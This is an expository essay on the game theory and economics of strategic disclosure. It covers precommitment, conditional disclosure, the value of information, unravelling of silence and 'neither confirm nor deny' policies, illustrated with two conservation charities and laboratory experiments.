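# Deciding what to reveal when others can exploit it: precommitment and conditional disclosure

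## When can information be used against the person who reveals it?

Strategic disclosure is the sharing of private information with someone whose interests only partly match one's own. A party that shares may gain help it could not get otherwise, but it also gives the listener a way to harm it. Game theorists study when people in this position will share information, and economists study how much others can infer from their silence. Philosophers of decision study a related case, in which an observer predicts someone's choice without being told anything.

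Suppose two conservation charities both want to keep a woodland from a developer. The first has learned from the owner's family when the wood will come up for sale and which terms would win it, but it cannot raise enough money alone. The second has the money but does not know about the sale. If the first explains its plan, the two can buy the wood and run it jointly. But the second could instead use the plan to buy the wood by itself and gain the donors and volunteers who follow whoever runs the site. *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the general problem of two agents who have a common interest but cannot coordinate on it, because coordinating would mean sharing something that one of them could use against the other.

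### The shared-plan example

Call the first charity the discloser and the second the receiver. The discloser moves first, and either shares the plan or stays silent. Silence ends the game. If the discloser shares, the receiver can honour the plan, acting on it only in the joint purchase, or exploit it, which means using the information so that the discloser ends up worse off than if it had kept quiet. With silence set at zero, the payoffs are these:

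| What happens | Discloser | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| The discloser stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| The discloser shares, the receiver honours | 3 | 3 |
| The discloser shares, the receiver exploits | −4 | 5 |

The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction, which *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes as finding the best choice at the last moves first, then taking those choices as given and stepping back to the moves before them. Here the receiver moves last and exploits, because it gets 5 by exploiting and only 3 by honouring. The discloser foresees this, compares −4 with 0, and says nothing. Both end up with 0, although both would have preferred 3. This happens even if the receiver has no malice, as long as the discloser can foresee that it prefers 5 to 3. That preference leaves the receiver 3 units worse off, just like the discloser, because it never gets the plan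 it would have exploited.

Silence is also the only equilibrium outcome. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of every player's strategy in which each strategy maximises that player's expected payoff, given the predicted strategies of the others. A strategy is a plan for every contingency, so the receiver's strategy includes what it would do with information it may never hear. If both charities believed that the discloser would share and the receiver would honour, the receiver would do better to exploit, so they could not both go on believing this.

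Some trust problems are easier than this one. In a game that Myerson analyses, two people each choose to be friendly or aggressive. Each gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that person gets 40 and the other gets 0. Someone who expects friendliness therefore does better by being friendly, so a community stuck in aggression could escape if its members came to expect friendliness from one another. Raising the discloser's expectations would not solve the charities' problem, because it would not change the receiver's payoff of 5.

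### What each party knows

So far the discloser has known exactly what the receiver wants, but more often it has to guess. It then needs a way to weigh a good outcome against a bad one. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it. The entry pairs this definition with the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility.

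Let p be the discloser's probability that the receiver will honour the plan. Sharing has an expected utility of 3p − 4(1 − p) = 7p − 4, and silence has an expected utility of 0, so the discloser should share only if p is at least 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If the discloser gains g when the receiver honours the plan and loses l when the receiver exploits it, the threshold is l/(g + l). With g still at 3, p must be at least 1/4 when l is 1 and at least 9/10 when l is 27. A discloser can therefore trust the same receiver with one secret but not another without being inconsistent. The receiver's own gain from exploiting the plan matters only through its effect on p.

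If the discloser knows that the receiver gets 5 from exploiting and 3 from honouring, p is zero, so p can rise above zero only if the discloser is unsure of the receiver's payoffs. Suppose some charities would suffer enough in conscience or reputation from breaking faith that exploiting is worth only 2 to them. These scrupulous receivers honour the plan and the opportunists exploit it, but the discloser can't tell them apart. In game theory, a player's type is everything it privately knows that bears on the payoffs. John Harsanyi extended equilibrium analysis to games with this kind of private information in 1967–68. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) states the resulting requirement, called Bayesian Nash equilibrium, that every type of every player does as well as it can, given the probabilities of the other players' types. If three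 receivers in five are scrupulous, p is 0.6 and sharing is worth 0.2 to the discloser. It therefore shares in equilibrium, although two times in five the receiver exploits the information and the discloser would have done better not to share.

Was sharing then a good idea? The answer depends on when one asks. Hahn and Yannelis, in *Efficiency and incentive compatibility in differential information economies*, distinguish three kinds of expected utility by the moment of evaluation:

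- Ex ante, before anyone knows anything, sharing is worth 0.2 to the discloser and 3.8 to a receiver that does not yet know its own type.
- At the interim stage each party knows its own type and nobody else's. The receiver now expects either 3 or 5, and the discloser still expects 0.2.
- Ex post, when everything is known, the discloser has either 3 or −4.

Disclosers also differ in type. A charity that discovers its plan is the fragile kind, with 27 to lose, will refuse at this interim stage to follow a practice of sharing, though it might have welcomed the practice ex ante if fragile plans are rare enough. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency that differ partly in the stage at which welfare is measured. It gives an example in which individuals may unanimously reject a decision rule that is efficient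 after allowing for incentives.

Some information is verifiable, meaning that its holder can withhold it but cannot fake it. Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that it is easier to prove something true than something false. For example, a reputable doctor can vouch for a person's health, and an auditor can vouch for a firm's costs. DiGiovanni and Clifton model this by letting a player announce a set of types that must include its true type, so the announcement can be vague but not false. Providing proof can also be dangerous. In one of their examples, a country that admits inspectors to demonstrate the strength of its army also shows them its weak point.

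In the woodland case, the first charity could produce a letter from the owner, but the second has no comparable evidence of what it will do next week, which is what the discloser most needs to know.

### Telling, and being predictable

The first charity chooses when its plan gets out, but people also give away information without choosing to, much of it about how they make decisions. *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, an essay on how others anticipate our choices, lists first impressions, facial expressions and habit among the ways this happens. At Google, its author sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, and pitched it to each a little differently, based on what seemed likely to appeal to them. The leads had not deliberately disclosed how they made decisions, but their colleague had a rough model of it and used that to tailor each pitch.

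The same essay illustrates the cost with a job interview. A candidate with a confident manner gets the job, worth $100,000, whether they then act boldly or timidly. A candidate with a shy manner does not get it, and if they then act boldly they also get laughed at, which costs them $10. Once the interview has started, timidity therefore looks like the safe choice, since it never does worse than boldness. But candidates who know they will act timidly have a shy manner from the start, and so lose the $100,000. The interviewer has used a fact about the candidate that the candidate never stated. Philosophers study a pure form of this situation in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor acts on a forecast of someone's choice before the person makes it.

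*Newcomblike problems are the norm* requires only that the observer's knowledge correlate with what the person will do. One reader rightly objected that correlation alone is too weak, because the signal must be one that would change if the person's disposition changed. If people from a certain town happen to be careful with secrets, a listener who learns where someone grew up has learned something relevant, but the speaker could not alter that signal by becoming more or less careful. A manner that gives away timidity does meet the condition, since a candidate who was going to be bold would not have it. The version of the essay on its author's blog includes this qualification.

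The charities are also exposed in this second way, because others can learn how they decide. The discloser's p is a prediction about the receiver, so a receiver known to exploit what it hears will seldom be told anything. If a discloser is known to share with any friendly caller, people can get its information by acting friendly. Keeping quiet about the plan does not help here, because others already know how the discloser decides, and they learned it without a conversation in which the discloser could have refused or set terms. The two channels can also operate at once. Schelling pointed out that merely proposing a bargain may reveal how eager one is for it, which discourages both sides from going first.

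### Promises, precommitments and conditions

A receiver that wants the plan will say that it would never misuse it. That assurance alone leaves the payoffs at 5 and 3, and an opportunist would offer it too. Schelling used the word "promise" more strictly, to mean a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and he thought one was necessary whenever an agreement leaves an incentive to cheat. His legal example is a corporation's right to be sued, without which it would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. Both would gain if the prisoner could bind himself to silence, but they may find no way to do it. Like the receiver, the prisoner would gladly give up the use of his information but cannot make that believable.

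Precommitment is fixing a choice in advance so that one will not reconsider it when the time comes. Schelling called the tactic a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so he would rather walk away, and a seller who knows this must choose between $16,000 and no sale. The bet helps the buyer only if the seller can see it, and even then the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to cancel it.

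A precommitment differs from a promise, which the person who receives it can release the other from keeping. In the house example, the seller would gladly release the buyer, and the tactic works only as long as he cannot. Both the person disclosing information and the person receiving it can precommit. In *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), a sender who can commit beforehand to a way of revealing information can secure a payoff at least as high as any the same sender could get in equilibrium without that power.

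A condition is a term that the discloser attaches to the disclosure. For example, the first charity will explain its plan only if the second agrees to something beforehand. A condition may restrict whom the receiver tells or what the receiver does, and the second kind is called a non-use condition. Secrecy alone would protect the first charity poorly, since the second could keep the plan confidential and still buy the wood. The receiver can decline the terms and hear nothing. If it accepts, its acceptance protects the discloser only to the extent that the promise or precommitment behind it is reliable.

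Conditional disclosure means following a rule that responds to what the other side does, and Schelling showed that such a rule can achieve what a fixed choice cannot. In one of his games, a player who commits to a single move gains only the first turn and still loses, but can win by committing to a different response to each of the opponent's two possible moves.

A discloser can insist on terms because it can still stay silent, so it has to set them before revealing the information. The receiver must then agree to limits on something it has not seen. This is one side of what economists call Arrow's paradox, in which a buyer cannot judge information without seeing it but has no need to pay once it has. If the first charity explains its plan and only afterwards asks the second not to act on it, the first can no longer withhold the plan to secure this retroactive condition.

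## Why can more information make a rational agent worse off?

The risks discussed so far come from revealing information, not from having it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent acting alone who can make a free observation before choosing should expect to do at least as well by looking first as by choosing at once.

A fair coin has landed out of sight. Act A pays 10 if the coin shows heads and 0 if it shows tails, while act B pays 4 either way. An agent who must choose without seeing the coin takes A and expects 5. If the agent can look first, it takes A after heads and B after tails, which raises its expected payoff by 2, to ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7.

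### Good's theorem

The proof, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out step by step, takes only a few lines. Let P(h, e) be the agent's probability that hypothesis h is true and that the observation turns out to be e. Let u(a, h) be the utility of act a if h is true. The agent then expects:

- choosing blind: max over a of [ Σₑ Σₕ P(h, e) u(a, h) ]
- looking first: Σₑ [ max over a of Σₕ P(h, e) u(a, h) ]

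The blind agent picks one act to cover every possible observation, whereas the agent who looks picks an act for each. The agent who looks could always pick the blind agent's act, so its total cannot be lower. It is higher unless one act is best for every observation. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government trying to maximise total net income does at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each US state as by imposing one regime on all of them.

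Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Ayer was criticizing the view that probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. On that view, a horse's probability of winning given its jockey is correct, and so is its probability given the jockey and a lot of other evidence. Good answered that the second probability is the better guide for betting. As Torsell shows, Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had left a similar proof in an unpublished note.

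A less reliable observation is worth less. Suppose the agent cannot see the coin but hears a report of it that is right 80 per cent of the time. After a report of heads, A is worth 8. After a report of tails, A is worth 2, so the agent switches to B, which is worth 4. Its expected payoff is therefore 6. If the report is right 60 per cent of the time, A is still worth 4 after a report of tails, the same as B, and the agent expects 5, the same as with no report. As *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) summarises, David Blackwell proved that, in general, the changes to a signal that can never raise a lone player's expected utility are exactly those that amount to adding noise.

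All of this concerns expected payoffs. An agent that hears a false report of tails takes 4 and misses 10, and would have done better that time without the report.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Good assumed that the agent can look at the information without spending money or time or losing opportunities. He also assumed that the agent will revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Two further assumptions are easier to overlook, and both can fail.

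More information can make a rational agent worse off when the agent cannot tell exactly which observation it has made. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance fixes the direction only to within one step, so if the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two bets are available at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the number is odd and the other paying $1 if it is even. Before looking, neither is worth buying. After a glance at 53, two of the three remaining numbers are even, so the observer buys the bet on even and loses. The observer loses in the same way at every position, because both neighbours of an odd number are even, and vice versa. The observer can foresee this, so it should refuse to look. It cannot correct the error after looking, because it does not know that its evidence was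 exactly "52, 53 or 54". If it did, it could work out that the hand was at 53.

Some philosophers deny that anyone can have evidence without knowing what that evidence is. Ahmed and Salow do not claim to settle this question, but they argue that a supposed platitude should not depend on the answer.

The other assumption is that looking at the information doesn't affect how well the acts turn out. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz gives the example of someone who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first read a summary that names the villain. The summary is free and accurate, but it spoils the novel. A reader of the post suggested that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading a fresh one. Describing the acts that way may save the theorem, but it doesn't give the person a reason to read the summary.

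Schwarz's next case involves a second person. A reliable predictor has filled two boxes. If she predicted that the agent would look out of the window to check for rain, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. Otherwise she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks each prediction equally likely. Without looking, it would take the white box and expect $1. If it looks, it will become confident that she foresaw this and take the black box, which at present it expects to hold only 50 cents. Assuming that one should judge acts by what they cause, the agent should keep away from the window. The weather has nothing to do with the boxes, and the damage comes entirely from someone else's response to the agent's being a person who looks. (Looking into a predictor's closed box raises a similar problem.)

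Competitors respond in the same way, even without unusual powers of prediction. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* notes that an agent investigating nature may, by doing so, change another part of its environment, its rivals.

### News that arrives before an agreement

Suppose Ada receives £100 if a coin lands heads, Ben receives £100 if it lands tails, and the other gets nothing. Each values an amount x at √x, so an extra pound matters less the more they already have. If they agree in advance to split the money, each gets £50 for certain, with a utility of about 7.07. If someone announces the result before they can agree, the winner no longer has a reason to share, so before the announcement each has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A certain £25 also has a utility of 5, so each would give up as much as half of a £50 share to prevent the announcement.

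Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect, although Jacques Drèze noticed the possibility earlier. In the standard example, people cannot usefully buy health insurance from one another once everybody knows who is ill. The fragile charity described earlier refused to follow a general practice of sharing for a similar reason.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, described a market in which public news neither helps nor harms traders. Each trader has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if conditions are good, which has a probability of 0.6, or 80 if they are bad. The traders are all alike, so they have nothing to exchange. A public forecast changes prices but not how much corn anyone ends up with, and expected utility is 9.54 with or without it. A trader who alone knows which state will occur can sell his claims to corn in the other state,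 since buyers still think it might happen. This raises his expected utility to 10.21. He can reach 10.88 if he first speculates with all his wealth and then releases the news, so he has a motive to disclose it, but only after he has traded.

Public news becomes useful once people can act on it. When Hirshleifer let each trader invest one unit of corn to produce extra corn for either a good year or a bad one, a forecast allowed everyone to invest for the right year. In real economies, public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but also makes it harder for them to insure one another. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects together. Even free and precise public information is undesirable where mutual insurance is the better protection.

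If Ada secretly learns the result, she agrees to share when she has lost and declines when she has won, which is worth about 8.54 to her on average, against 3.54 for Ben. But if Ben knows that she has seen the coin, he can infer from her willingness to share that she has lost. He then refuses, and each is back to an average of 5.

### When others know that one knows

The same thing can happen between the two charities. In the shared-plan example, exploiting was always worth 5 to the receiver. Suppose instead that it is worth 5 if donors would support the receiver in running the wood alone and 0 otherwise, with each case equally likely. Honouring the plan is worth 3 either way. Before the discloser decides whether to share, the receiver can survey its donors at no cost.

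A receiver that has not done a survey expects 2.5 from exploiting the plan and 3 from honouring it, so it honours it. The discloser can work this out, so it shares the plan and both get 3. If the receiver has done the survey, it will exploit the plan whenever the result is favourable, which is half the time. The discloser then has a 1/2 chance of being treated honourably, which is below the 4/7 it needs, so it stays silent and the receiver ends up 3 worse off, even though the survey was free and accurate.

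The receiver's expected payoff depends on what it has done and on what the discloser believes it has done:

| | Discloser believes there was no survey | Discloser believes there was a survey |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver made no survey | 3 | 0 |
| Receiver made the survey | 4 | 0 |

The survey never hurts the receiver within either column. A receiver that surveys in secret still hears the plan and gets 5 or 3, depending on the result. The loss comes from moving between columns, which happens when the discloser finds out about the survey and withholds the plan.

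Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, separates the effect of having information from the effect of other players knowing that one has it. The usual demonstrations that information can hurt compare two different games, one where a player lacks the information and one where the player has it. The other players know which game they are in, so their beliefs change along with the player's information. Neyman argued that the two situations should instead be compared within one larger game. He proved that, in this larger game, a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium when their own information becomes finer and everyone else's stays the same.

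In the charities' case, the larger game could begin with a probability π that the receiver has made the survey. The discloser knows π but not whether the survey was made. The probability that the receiver honours the plan is then 1 − π/2, and the discloser shares as long as π is no more than 6/7. When the discloser shares, a receiver with the survey expects 4 and a receiver without it expects 3. When π is above 6/7, the discloser doesn't share and either kind of receiver gets nothing. Having the survey therefore never makes the receiver worse off at a given π, but a reputation for making surveys may well do so by raising π.

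Neyman's theorem establishes what causes the harm, but the harm is still real for someone deciding whether to learn something in public, because that choice affects what other people will believe.

Outsiders can use this effect to influence a game. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir study which outcomes a "maven", someone who has relevant information but does not play, can bring about by choosing what to tell the players. Suppose a pollster holds the survey results. The receiver expects 3 if the pollster says nothing and 4 if the pollster tells it the result privately. It gets nothing if the discloser knows that the receiver has been told the result but does not learn the result itself. If both charities learn the result, the discloser shares only when the receiver would not gain from exploiting what is shared, and each expects 1.5.

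### Choosing not to know

The receiver would therefore like to forgo the survey and have the discloser know it. A private resolution is not enough, because once the discloser has shared, nothing the receiver learns can affect that decision. The receiver is then back in the situation Good described, where a free look raises its expected payoff from 3 to 4. A discloser that cannot observe the receiver will expect it to look, and will keep quiet. The receiver must therefore precommit to not looking, in a way the discloser can see. If it has already looked, it could restore its position only by forgetting what it learned in a way the discloser could verify.

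Schelling described a buyer who gained by making an enforceable bet against himself, and saw that ignorance and absence can work in the same way. A threat cannot influence someone who never receives it, so a person who is visibly out of reach may be safer from extortion than one who answers the telephone. Ignorance can also help in bargaining. Suppose two people can divide 10 units, and each names a demand. Both get what they demanded if the total is no more than 10, and otherwise both get nothing. If the second person sees the first demand before choosing, the first can demand 9, knowing that the second will prefer 1 to nothing. If the first knows that the second cannot see the demand, asking for 9 is risky, and an even split becomes the obvious choice for both. Other divisions are also equilibria, so ignorance improves the second person's prospects but does not guarantee a better result.

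People do not find this obvious. In *Do people make strategic commitments?*, Poulsen and Roos (2010) tested a game of this kind, in which the responding player could commit beforehand not to see the proposer's demand. Subjects learned to make this commitment only after substantial time, whereas most of them took useful information from the start. When proposers could not observe the commitment, it had no significant effect on how people played, as the theory predicts.

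People can also commit less than theory recommends, even when the advantage is plain. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment on the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The experiment let responders commit in advance to rejecting proposals. When only the responder could commit, responders had the same incentives as ordinary proposers but used their power less aggressively than proposers did.

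Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, tested the refusal of free information more directly. They used three environments, each with two possible games. In one environment the players' interests coincided in both games, and in another they conflicted in both. The third combined a game of common interests with a game of conflict, much as the donors' attitude decides whether the receiver gains more by honouring the plan or exploiting it. Subjects played in pairs. After seeing both games, each chose whether to learn, at no cost, which one they were playing, and was told the other's choice before play began.

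*Strategic commitment to forgo information* reports that subjects gave up information broadly as the theory of rational play predicts, and recognised that doing so could lead the other player to cooperate more. This is more encouraging than the slow learning that Poulsen and Roos observed, but the two experiments used different games, so the contrast may reflect how easy each game was to understand. Kandel and colleagues' subjects were also spared the hardest part, because a player who declined to learn the game did not have to convince anyone that they had stayed uninformed. The second charity, by contrast, would have to persuade the first that it had not surveyed its donors and would not do so later.

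## Does staying silent protect a secret?

In the shared-plan example, the first charity could always stay silent, which was worth 0. That value holds only if the second charity learns nothing from the silence. If people know that someone has information and could show it to them, they may wonder why they haven't seen it, and their conclusion can do as much damage as the information would have.

### How silence unravels

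Suppose sellers have goods of quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, in equal numbers. Each seller knows the quality of its goods and can prove it for free, perhaps by letting buyers test them. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller stays silent, buyers pay the average, 2.5.

Sellers of quality 3 and 4 can get more than 2.5 by proving their quality. Once they do, the silent sellers are those of quality 1 and 2, so buyers pay only 1.5 for a silent seller's goods. Sellers of quality 2 then prefer to prove their quality as well. Only sellers of quality 1 might still stay silent, so buyers can infer that a silent seller's quality is 1, and these sellers receive 1 whether or not they prove it.

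Economists call this process unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) set out the argument. The steps need not happen one after another in a real market, because buyers and sellers can work through them before anyone trades. If the silent sellers differ in quality, buyers pay the average value of what they sell, and sellers whose goods are worth more would gain by proving it. The silent sellers must therefore all have the same quality, and it must be the lowest, because if they all had quality 3, sellers of quality 1 and 2 would stay silent too.

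Vagueness does not help the sellers either. The salesman in Milgrom's model may be as vague as he likes, as long as what he reports is true. A buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" some standard may infer that it does not exceed it by much. Milgrom's proof compares the quality a buyer would estimate after seeing all the data with the quality the buyer estimates from the salesman's report. The second estimate is never lower than the first, because the salesman chooses the report. But averaged over everything the salesman might know, the two estimates must be equal, because the buyer correctly allows for the salesman's motives. They must therefore be equal in every case, so the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer.

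The result depends on these assumptions:

- The sellers' evidence is verifiable.
- Showing the evidence costs nothing and does the seller no other harm.
- Buyers know that every seller has the evidence. As Milgrom puts it, the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know".
- Every seller wants buyers to think its quality is higher, whatever that quality is.
- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, and sellers expect them to.
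- Sellers decide what to show after learning their quality, and cannot bind themselves beforehand.

All sellers staying silent can be a Nash equilibrium. If buyers ignore all evidence, sellers have no reason to show any, and neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Milgrom thought it unreasonable for a buyer to ignore even very precise information, so he also required buyers to act in their own interest after any report, even an unexpected one. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) studies receivers with more general preferences and identifies conditions under which unravelling still happens.

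Limited attention can also protect a secret. Milgrom considered a salesman with several pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only some of them. In one equilibrium the salesman shows as many of the most favourable pieces as the buyer can absorb. The buyer then assumes only that the rest are no better than the weakest piece shown, rather than that they are as bad as possible. Similarly, a job applicant who may send only three references can keep a poor fourth one private.

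### When there may be nothing to show

Milgrom suggested but did not pursue a further change, in which the buyer cannot verify how much data the salesman has. Ronald Dye's 1985 model has this feature. A discloser may have no evidence, and if so, it cannot prove that it has none.

Let quality be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that each seller has a one-half chance of having no evidence of its quality. Let t be the price buyers pay when a seller stays silent. A seller with evidence shows it if its quality is above t and stays silent if it is below. Two groups are then silent:

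- Half of all sellers have no evidence. Their average quality is ½.
- A further ½t of all sellers have evidence of a quality below t. Their average quality is ½t.

Buyers pay the average quality of the two groups combined, so

t = (½ × ½ + ½t × ½t) / (½ + ½t).

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Informed sellers whose quality is below this level stay silent, and the rest disclose.

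Silence now protects the sellers who are hiding something, because buyers cannot tell them from the sellers who have no evidence. About 29 per cent of silent sellers are hiding something. Their average quality is about 0.207, but they receive 0.414. This gain comes at the expense of the sellers without evidence, who also receive 0.414 although their average quality is 0.5.

If the chance of having no evidence is p, the same calculation gives a threshold of √p/(1 + √p). As p approaches zero, so does the threshold, and unravelling becomes complete again, but the threshold falls slowly. If only one seller in a hundred lacks evidence, it is still about 0.09, so roughly the worst 9 per cent of informed sellers can hide among them by staying silent and be paid more, on average, than their goods are worth.

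*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise finds that unravelling stops once the receiver is unsure what the sender knows. It mentions Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general whose motives were still unclear about ten years later. A witness who claims not to remember may have forgotten or may be concealing something, and the questioner has to allow for both.

### When proof is costly or reveals too much

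Sellers may also stay silent because disclosure is expensive, a case Robert Verrecchia analysed in 1983. Suppose every seller has evidence, but showing it costs 0.1, perhaps for an audit. With quality again spread evenly between 0 and 1, sellers below 0.2 stay silent and buyers pay them 0.1, their average quality. A seller of quality exactly 0.2 gets 0.1 either way, because disclosing would bring in 0.2 minus the 0.1 cost. Sellers hide less by staying silent here than in Dye's model, because buyers know that every silent seller is in the bottom fifth of the market and are unsure only of its place there.

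Proving quality may itself be costly. In the example of the four sellers, suppose that the best product contains a new design. Its seller can prove that its quality is 4 only through a demonstration that would let competitors copy the design, at a loss of 3.5 to the seller. Disclosing would leave the seller with only 0.5, so it stays silent. The seller of quality 3 can prove its quality without this loss, so it discloses. The sellers of quality 1, 2 and 4 stay silent, and buyers pay each of them the average of their qualities, about 2.33. The unravelling stops because the seller of quality 2 would get less than that by proving its quality.

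Buyers in this market can't assume the worst of a silent seller, because even the best seller has a good reason to stay silent. Similarly, the country with a strong army has a reason to keep inspectors out, because they would also see its weak point. The first charity has a reason to withhold the owner's letter proving it has a plan if the letter also contains the date and terms of the sale.

### What people make of silence in experiments

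Even when all the conditions for unravelling hold, people have to work through the reasoning that leads to it. Suppose the buyers of the four goods are too trusting and pay a silent seller 2.2. Sellers with goods of quality 1 and 2 then stay silent, and buyers overpay them by 0.7 on average.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple laboratory game with one sender and one receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers' actions and stated beliefs showed that they were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. The more senders expected receivers to give them the benefit of the doubt, the more they withheld, and their stated expectations were accurate on average.

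That held when receivers did not get repeated feedback, so a discloser may get away with staying silent towards a stranger, but not towards someone who has often found out afterwards what it was hiding. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) cites field studies in which unravelling failed outside the laboratory, for food nutrition labels and for the hygiene grade cards that restaurants display.

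Their own experiment tested whether a sender who can commit to a way of communicating reveals more or less than one who cannot. In theory, the answer depends on whether the information is verifiable. In each round, the computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, while the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender could send "red", "blue" or a blank under the unverifiable rule, but only the ball's true colour or a blank under the verifiable rule.

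Before seeing the ball, the sender publicly chose how often to send each message for each colour. The sender then saw the ball and could privately change that choice. The computer followed the public choice with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent, depending on the treatment, and the private revision otherwise. Fréchette and colleagues ran these six treatments with 384 subjects. Each subject played 25 rounds of a single treatment, changing partners between rounds.

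Under the verifiable rule, a sender with no commitment will show a red ball whenever it has one, so a blank means blue and the receiver guesses red one time in three. A fully committed sender can do better by sending a blank whenever the ball is red. When the ball is blue, it shows the colour half the time and sends a blank the other half. A blank is now equally likely to come from a red ball or a blue one, which is just enough for a rational receiver to guess red. The receiver does so two times in three, and the sender's expected earnings rise from about $0.67 to $1.33. The whole gain comes from staying silent about red balls, even though the sender would want to show them once it saw them.

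Under the unverifiable rule, commitment should make the sender reveal more. Without commitment, a sender would claim "red" for every ball, so the message carries no information and the receiver always guesses blue. A sender who commits to reporting half of the blue balls as blue makes "red" believable enough to act on.

The experimenters used the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make to measure how much senders revealed. A correlation of 1 means the sender fully revealed the colour, and 0 means the sender's messages were useless.

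| Chance that the public choice applied | Verifiable: predicted | Verifiable: observed | Unverifiable: predicted | Unverifiable: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Commitment changed behaviour in the predicted directions, but the effect was small under the verifiable rule. The correlation fell by 0.13 between the weakest and the strongest commitment, about a quarter of the predicted fall. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to "commitment blind" senders, who act as though they could not commit even when they can. These senders show a red ball because showing it looks attractive at that moment.

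The 80 per cent treatment shows the temptation most directly, because each sender made both a public choice and a private revision. Under the verifiable rule, the correlation with the ball's colour was 0.83 for the public choices and 0.99 for the revisions. Senders who had planned to keep quiet about some red balls showed them once they were free to.

Receivers also relied less on the sender's public choice when it was less binding. With full commitment, they guessed red 56 percentage points more often after a blank that the public choice made more likely to mean red than after one it made more likely to mean blue. When the public choice had only a 20 per cent chance of applying, the difference was 14 points. Announcing a practice of staying silent does little to help someone if others think they will depart from it.

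### Neither confirm nor deny

A refusal to answer hides something only if the same person also refuses when there is nothing to hide. This is the idea behind the reply "neither confirm nor deny", which the US Navy has long given when asked whether a particular ship carries nuclear weapons. If the navy said no for every ship without them and declined to comment on the rest, anyone could work out which ships had them.

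Suppose other charities ask the first charity every month whether it knows of a woodland coming up for sale, and it does in one month out of ten. It cannot prove that it knows of none, but people believe it when it says so because it is known for honesty. If it answers "no" whenever that is true and declines to comment otherwise, each refusal reveals that it knows of a woodland. If it declines every month, the others learn nothing from a refusal, and the probability that it knows of one remains one in ten.

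The charity could also refuse in only some of the months when it has no plan. If it refuses in half of them, a refusal raises the probability of a plan from 10 to 18 per cent. If it refuses in a tenth of them, the probability rises to 53 per cent. Even refusing every month cannot lower the probability below the 10 per cent that everyone already assumed, so the policy is of little use to an organisation that everybody expects to have a secret.

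Under this policy, the charity gives up the value of every honest denial it could have made. Suppose a believed denial is worth b to the charity, because the others then share their own leads, and that it loses L if it reveals a plan. Suppose also that a one-in-ten suspicion does it no harm. Refusing every month is then better than refusing only when there is a plan if 0.1 × L > 0.9 × b, which means the loss from exposure must be more than nine times the value of a denial. The charity gives up more denials for each plan it protects when plans are rarer.

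In 1985, New Zealand turned away the American destroyer USS Buchanan under its ban on nuclear-armed ships because the United States would not say whether the ship was carrying nuclear weapons. A denial might have got the ship into port, but if the United States had then refused to answer about another ship, its refusal would have suggested that ship was armed with them.

The charity will feel the same pressure in any month when it has no plan. A truthful "no" would help it immediately and do damage only later, when it next had to refuse to answer. If it decides case by case, it will tend to answer whenever the answer is harmless, much as the senders in the experiment showed their red balls. It therefore has to set the policy in advance and keep to it even in months when doing so seems pointless. The policy also has to cover a wide enough range of questions, because refusing to comment only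 on woodland tells people where to look. A request for secrecy can be a similar clue.

If the charity always stays silent, it also misses out on the joint purchase in any month when it has a plan and a partner that would have honoured it.

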